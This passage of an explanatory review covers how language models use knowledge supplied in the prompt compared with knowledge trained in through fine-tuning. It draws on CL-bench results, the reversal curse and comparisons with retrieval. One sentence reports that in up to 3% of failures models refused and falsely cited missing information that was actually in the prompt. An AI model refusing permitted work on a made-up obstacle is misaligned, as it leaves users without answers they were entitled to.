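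The experts kept the necessary knowledge out of the models' training data in three ways. They invented material, such as the laws and precedents of an imaginary country. They altered real material, for example by changing a scientific definition, which also tests whether a model will follow the text when it contradicts the model's stored knowledge. They also used very new or obscure sources, such as the manual of a newly released product. Each prompt contains everything the task requires, so the model doesn't have to retrieve anything.

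| Kind of context | Tasks | Average input (tokens) | Solved by GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge, such as an invented legal system | 663 | 8,300 | 25.3% |
| Rules, such as a new game or programming language | 566 | 12,200 | 23.7% |
| Procedures, such as a product manual | 471 | 8,500 | 23.8% |
| Data or simulations from which the model must infer a law | 199 | 16,700 | 18.1% |

GPT-5.1 was the best of the ten models in the main comparison, solving 23.7% of all the tasks against an average of 17.2%. When Dou and colleagues removed the documents from a random sample of 1,000 tasks, GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of them. That fits the ceiling on accuracy and shows that nearly all the tasks it solved depended on the documents.

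For each task, the experts wrote a list of yes-or-no requirements, called rubrics. Tasks had 16.6 rubrics on average, and one had 114. A rubric might be that the answer gives a particular budget figure or avoids a forbidden step. Another copy of GPT-5.1 checked each answer against the list, and a task counted as solved only if the answer met every rubric. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen 3 Max agreed with its verdicts more than 90% of the time, as did human annotators on 100 answers.

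In one task, the prompt contained the documentation of a drone delivery system. The user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods in gusty wind and told the model to skip the safety checks by using a function that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro rightly refused to use that function and offered a safe alternative, but it left out the request for airspace clearance described in the documentation and did not fill in the drone's number or the destination. It scored zero because it met only two of the four rubrics.

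Dou and colleagues also sorted the failed answers by type of error. One answer can contain several errors, so the figures in a row add up to more than 100%.

| Model | Tasks solved | Failures that ignored relevant text | Failures that misused it | Failures with a format error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 55.3% | 61.5% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 56.0% | 66.0% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | 59.3% | 65.4% | 33.9% |
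| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 66.1% | 60.0% | 38.4% |

Better models ignored the text somewhat less often than the others but misused it about as often. In up to 3% of failures the model refused, typically citing missing information that was actually in the prompt. GPT-5.2 did worse than its predecessor. It failed to follow long chains of cause and effect and broke rules stated explicitly in the documents.

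Models scored lower on longer inputs. Most solved 25–35% of tasks when the context was shorter than 4,000 tokens and 5–10% when it was longer than 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best at that length, solving 16.2%. Part of the drop comes from task type, since the hardest kind of task, inferring a law from data, also has the longest contexts. Scores also varied widely with the kind of knowledge involved. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that required finding and applying regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%, but most models solved less than 15% of those based on an invented mathematical system. More reasoning helped only a little, raising GPT-5.1's score from 21.2% at its lowest setting to 23.7% at its highest.

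CL-bench has no human scores. The experts who wrote a context could not fairly be tested on it, and outsiders might lack the background. Without human scores, it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from poor learning and how much from a standard that a careful person would also often miss.

### Near misses

The low scores are partly due to the scoring, which fails an answer if it misses a single rubric. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, found that GPT-5.1 at its medium reasoning setting met 76% of the individual rubrics but solved only 22.6% of the tasks. If errors were independent, a model that met 76% of the rubrics would solve only 1% of tasks with the average 16.6 rubrics, and it would have to meet 96% to solve half of them. The model solved far more than 1% because errors cluster in the hard tasks.

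Zhong and colleagues first tried to improve access to the text by testing twelve published methods that search the context, reorganise it or have the model check its own answer. The best, which arranges the text as a network of linked facts, scored 23.3%, and most did worse than giving GPT-5.1 the whole context. All twelve scores are multiples of a third of a percentage point, which suggests a sample of 300 tasks, where differences of two or three points could be chance. Better retrieval has little to add here because everything relevant is already in the prompt.

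About 23% of the rubrics tested content, meaning which facts the answer states. About 55% tested "local specifications", the paper's term for rules in the documents about how an answer must be built. The remaining 22% were ambiguous. In one example, the model has to find gaps in a stream of numbered events, and the documents require it to mark each gap with one exact warning label. An answer that finds the gap but omits the label fails. GPT-5.1 missed 281 tasks by a single rubric, and in 75% of them that rubric was a specification.

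Users seldom repeat such rules in their question. Zhong and colleagues estimate that a model could infer only 23% of the specifications from the question alone, while 95.5% could be traced to something in the context. This helps explain why search methods helped so little, because a search for passages that resemble the question will not find a general rule from another chapter. For Marlow, the policy might require every reply about spending to cite the section number, but the sentence that imposes this rule would not mention team leaders or purchases.

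However, "specification" is a broad category. Its largest group, 43% of the items, covers validation checks and edge cases, and deciding whether an edge case applies may require as much understanding as stating a fact. The diagnosis therefore does not divide neatly into knowing the facts and following the format.

Zhong and colleagues had the model work in four passes. It lists the rules in the context that a valid answer must obey, drafts an answer using the list, checks the draft against each rule, and fixes any violations. The share of tasks solved rose from 22.6% to 28.1% for GPT-5.1, from 16.1% to 22.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 14.1% to 19.4% for Qwen3.5-27B. Lists taken from other tasks lowered scores below the starting point, and general self-criticism with the same amount of computing gave no gain, so the improvement came from the rules themselves. The lists covered 94.4% of the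 specification rubrics, but GPT-5.1 still failed 72% of the tasks, so writing a rule down does not ensure that the model will follow it.

Other methods have produced gains of a similar size. In *From Context to Skills* (2026), Si, Zhao and colleagues had one copy of a model write test questions about a context while another tried to answer them. Whenever the second copy failed, the system added what that copy had missed to a set of notes, which went into the prompt for the real tasks. This raised GPT-5.1's score from 21.1% to 25.8% and GPT-4.1's from 11.1% to 16.5%. *ContextGuard* (2026), which has a model check its own answers, raised the score of the small Qwen3.5-9B from 10.4% to 15.8%. All of these methods use more computation per task and leave most tasks unsolved. The models in these studies date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

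### Chats, notes and logs

*CL-bench Life* (2026), from the same group as CL-bench, tests models on 405 of people's own records, including group chats, personal notes, edit histories, game logs and fitness records. These are messier than CL-bench's contexts, which experts wrote and arranged for a reader. Under the same scoring, the ten models averaged 13.8% of tasks solved, and the best, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3%. Without the records, GPT-5.4 solved 1.7%.

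Length mattered less than in the first test. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 did best on the longest contexts, solving 23.1% of those above 32,000 tokens. Format errors were also rarer, at 11–16% of failures. In more than three quarters of the failures, the model had used the relevant text but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. In group chats, the most common mistake was confusing people's roles. In one chat among three colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro took Alice to be the senior colleague because she had set up the channel and written its rules, although the messages showed that Clara made the final decisions.

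The hardest records were long series of personal measurements, such as workouts before and after an injury, from which the model had to tell a real recovery from a plateau. No model solved more than 10.4% of these tasks. Each entry is simple and present in the prompt, but the answer depends on the trend across hundreds of them.

GPT-5.4's score rises from 19% to about 77% under a looser rule that counts a task as solved if the answer meets at least 60% of the rubrics. Repeated attempts help less. On a sample of 50 tasks, the chance that at least one attempt succeeded grew slowly after eight tries, and the chance that every attempt succeeded dropped quickly. For many of the tasks that GPT-5.4 can solve, success on a given try is partly luck, even with all the facts in the prompt.

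## Training the missing facts into the model

Marlow could also fine-tune a model on its expense policy, so that employees could ask about the approval limit without including the relevant clause in the prompt. Continued pretraining trains the model to predict the next token of the policy's text, while supervised fine-tuning trains it on questions about the policy paired with their answers.

A training step on "A team leader may approve purchases of up to €750" raises the probability of "750" after those words, but the employee's question will use other words. The prompt no longer contains the clause, so attention heads can't match it with the question. Training must already have linked the figure to something that the question will activate.

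### Slow learning and new errors

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied this with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, and short questions about places, people and organisations. The model first answered each question 170 times, using ten different few-shot prompts. The researchers classed a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong, which happened for 36% of the facts. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on facts in none of the sets.

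The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on the test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it reproduced every training answer, but it did worse on the test. A simple formula described the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3·K − 8.3·U

Here K is the share of the training set consisting of known facts that the model has learned, and U is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half of the set is unknown, learning that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

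The damage was worst when all the training facts were unknown. On questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly, accuracy fell from 95.6% at the early peak to 55.8% after 50 passes. Fine-tuning on some kinds of fact, such as where places are, also made the model worse at unrelated kinds, such as who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to give answers not based on its stored knowledge. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports a related explanation from earlier work, that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. Marlow's €750 might then appear in answers about other firms.

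Stopping early avoids the harm but leaves most of the new facts unlearned, so it doesn't help Marlow. The researchers also tried replacing the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know". After 50 passes, this reduced wrong answers from 61% of all test questions to 21%, and right answers from 39% to 34%. The model becomes more cautious but doesn't learn the facts. The study covered only one model, and each fact appeared as a single question and answer.

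### Facts that work in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. For one group of 30 facts, every training sentence put the description before the name, and for another group the name came first. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The training data also described other invented people in both orders, so that the model could learn that such sentences can be reversed.

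| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When asked the reversed questions, the models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. Neither larger models nor more data helped. But when Berglund and colleagues put the same sentences in the prompt, with three worked examples of the task, GPT-3 reversed them correctly every time.

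The training objective may explain why. If Marlow trains a model on "The Leeds branch is cost centre 14", each step raises the probability of "14" after a mention of Leeds. Training on that sentence doesn't require the model to predict "Leeds" from "cost centre 14", so the model may fail when an accountant asks which branch has that number.

Facts from pretraining show a milder form of the same gap. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parents it had named, it identified the child only 33% of the time. Web text usually mentions the celebrity first. The gap is much smaller in GPT-5's recall of Wikipedia facts, possibly because common facts appear in text in both orders, which will not be true of facts in a firm's single policy document. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both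 forwards and with its words reversed, keeping names intact, to supply the missing order. The models did far better on reversed questions.

### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Reversal is only one kind of inference. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared what Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash could infer from invented facts in its prompt with what it could infer from the same facts after fine-tuning on them.

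On reversed facts about Berglund and colleagues' celebrities, the model was almost always right when the data were in the prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning. The test offered a choice of names, and the fine-tuned model favoured those it had been trained to produce, regardless of the question. In another test, the model had to complete syllogisms about nonsense words, for example by concluding from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" that all troff are yomp. It scored somewhat above chance after fine-tuning and much better with the data in the prompt.

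The gap between fine-tuning and prompting narrowed when the facts formed a connected system. Lampinen and colleagues took a hierarchy of 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense, and wrote 2,200 short articles about it. After fine-tuning on these, the model could reverse some facts, perhaps because other sentences supported the same conclusions. Putting the articles in the prompt still worked moderately better. Neither method did well on categories when the articles gave only their parent category.

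These results come from one model, and the researchers note that nonsense words may have made reasoning from the prompt harder. For the largest datasets, they also put only an eighth of the articles in the prompt, because longer prompts caused interference. To improve fine-tuning, they had a model read the documents in its prompt and write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, then added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set often did better than putting the documents in the prompt.

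Larger models still have this problem. In experiments from *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026), models could repeat new facts after a few passes through the data, but their accuracy on questions that required chaining those facts never exceeded 61%. For Marlow, finding out who can approve a €900 printer in Leeds takes at least two facts, the approval limits and the department head's name.

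### Learning a fact and learning to retrieve it

A fine-tuned model that fails on a reworded question may have learned the fact badly, or it may have learned it well but be unable to retrieve it from that wording. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) separated these explanations by training in two stages.

In the first stage, one copy of a small open model (Pythia-410M) learned the capitals of 1,000 invented countries from plain statements only. Another copy saw the same facts as plain statements and in four other forms, including a question and a dialogue. In the second stage, both copies were trained on the same plain statements of 1,000 new capitals. The table shows how often each copy then produced the new capitals.

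| Request | First stage: statements only | First stage: five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Only the first request matches a form used in training. Both copies had learned the new facts equally well, so the difference must come from what they learned before seeing those facts. The statements-only copy still scored zero on the third request after training four times as long on the new facts. In the earlier formula for closed-book questions, k was nearly one for both copies, and e ranged from zero to nearly one depending on the wording.

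Little of what the first stage taught was specific to capitals. A first stage about currencies worked almost as well, and even one with wrong capitals raised the score on the third request to 63.9%. Similarly, Vasudeva and colleagues' tiny network learned to recall stored facts from bare pairs after practising on other subjects.

Jang and colleagues traced the failure to the list of numbers at the last token before the answer. When they replaced this list in the statements-only copy with the one that "The capital of X is" produces, accuracy on the third request rose from zero to 96.3%. The opposite swap made a successful request fail. Lists from other countries, or from questions about currencies, worked nearly as well. So the list carries a general signal to retrieve an answer, much as a function vector carries a task, and the fact itself comes from elsewhere.

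The result is limited because performance improved little on requests that shared no pair of neighbouring tokens with the first-stage forms (last two rows of the table), and because the models were small. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 60% of the list requests after training on statements alone, so models with broader pretraining may already have much of this ability.

### Rewriting the documents

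If a model can recall a fact only when the prompt's wording is close to its training text, the obvious remedy is to train it on many wordings of that fact. A firm's policy may state a rule only once, but another model can rewrite the policy thousands of times in different words.

*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025), a study done at Meta, compared several ways of training facts into a model. The researchers fine-tuned the version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights on the source documents for two sets of questions. One set had 3,449 hard questions answerable from Wikipedia, and the other was about companies' financial reports. Each rewriting method generated about four billion words. In the researchers' own method, Active Reading, a model first reads a document and proposes ways to study it, such as drawing up a timeline, linking its facts to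 related ones or writing a quiz. The model then carries out each proposal, and the results are used as training text.

| Training text | Wikipedia questions | Financial questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% | 26.8% |
| None, but the right document in the prompt | 65.9% | 44.4% |

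Training on repeated copies of the documents helped little. Active Reading almost matched having the right document in the prompt on the Wikipedia questions, but this comparison makes it look better than it is, because the untuned 8-billion-weight model is poor at answering from a document in its prompt. An instruction-trained Llama with 70 billion weights scored 90.6% with the documents in its prompt. On the financial questions, many of which require reasoning, putting the documents in the prompt still worked much better than Active Reading.

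The methods did not differ much in how often their text contained the answers. Generated questions and answers contained them most often, yet led to lower scores than Active Reading. Lin and colleagues think Active Reading scored higher because its texts were more varied, since they repeated each other's phrases least.

When the researchers added 16 times as many other Wikipedia articles to the collection, the score on the original questions dropped sharply. They recovered it by making each training step larger and mixing in a lot of ordinary pretraining text. With these changes, they trained the same small model on a trillion generated tokens covering all of Wikipedia. Its score on the full SimpleQA test rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, close to the 24.9% of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights.

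### Fine-tuning compared with retrieval

Two studies tested seven-billion-parameter models on four-option multiple-choice questions about events after their training cutoffs. For *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), Ovadia, Brief and colleagues wrote 910 questions about American events from August to November 2023. For *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026), Yang, Song and colleagues generated over 10,000 questions about events in 2024, each meant to require more than one fact. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B.

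| Method | Events of 2023 | Events of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 48.1% | 27.6% |
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 50.4% | 32.0% |
| The same, with ten paraphrases of each passage | 58.8% | not tested |
| Retrieval | 87.5% | 65.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions | not tested | 81.3% |

Continued pretraining on the articles alone added little in either study. In Ovadia and colleagues' test, it lowered Llama 2's score from 35.3% to 21.9%, which is below chance. Accuracy rose with every paraphrase they added, but retrieval remained far more accurate. Their test suited retrieval because each question came from a single passage.

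The 81.3% for supervised fine-tuning may overstate how well the model learned the facts. Yang and colleagues trained it on questions that DeepSeek had written about the events and tested it on questions that GPT-4 had written from the same passages, so many test questions probably resembled training questions. The fine-tuned model could also only choose among four options. A firm that can foresee its employees' questions might get similar results, but it would have to write the questions first.

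More recent training methods have beaten retrieval in some settings. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated up to 700 million tokens from 265 short stories totalling about 1.6 million tokens. Training on only rewritten documents or only generated questions stopped improving accuracy before it matched retrieval. An equal mixture of the two reached 67.0% on questions about the stories, about two points above retrieval. Documents mixed with questions from an unrelated medical collection also did better than documents alone, which fits Jang and colleagues' finding that practice in retrieving carries over to other facts. With a further refinement, the method beat retrieval in five of six combinations of model and test. The margins were small, averaging 2.6% of retrieval's score, but the gain was 9.1% when the trained models also used retrieval. Ovadia and colleagues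 had found that fine-tuned models did slightly worse with retrieval than models that had not been fine-tuned, so the benefit of combining the two seems to depend on how good the training is.

### Cost, updates and privacy

Fine-tuning costs more than retrieval at the start but doesn't make every prompt longer. If Marlow's system adds 2,000 tokens to each question, it will read as many tokens over 350,000 questions as Han and colleagues generated for their 265 stories. The break-even point is probably later, since generating a token usually costs more than reading one and training adds to the cost. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes training cheaper by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), it cuts the number of trained weights by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Larger models also need less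 rewritten text. Han and colleagues estimated that, to match retrieval, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights needed 102 times as many generated tokens as the original documents contained, and one with 1.7 billion needed 813 times as many.

Facts are easier to update with retrieval than with fine-tuning. If Marlow raises the limit to €900, someone replaces one file in the index, and the next answer can use the new figure. A fine-tuned model may still give the old €750 for some wordings of the question, even after the firm has trained it again. Each round of training also risks damaging the model's other abilities, as happened in Gekhman and colleagues' study. Lin and colleagues limited this forgetting by using ordinary pretraining data for about half of their training text, which makes training more expensive.

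Private data are also a problem for fine-tuning, because weights have no access controls. A search program can check which files an employee may open before it copies anything into the prompt, but anyone who can query a fine-tuned model can try to extract whatever it learned, including salaries or customer names. Golchin and colleagues' experiments showed that models can reproduce training text word for word. Deleting a customer's record from an index is also simple, whereas the only sure way to remove it from the weights is to return to an earlier version and train again without it. Retrieval alone does not keep the data secret, since whoever runs the model receives the retrieved passages with each question. A firm that cannot allow that has to run an open model on its own computers.
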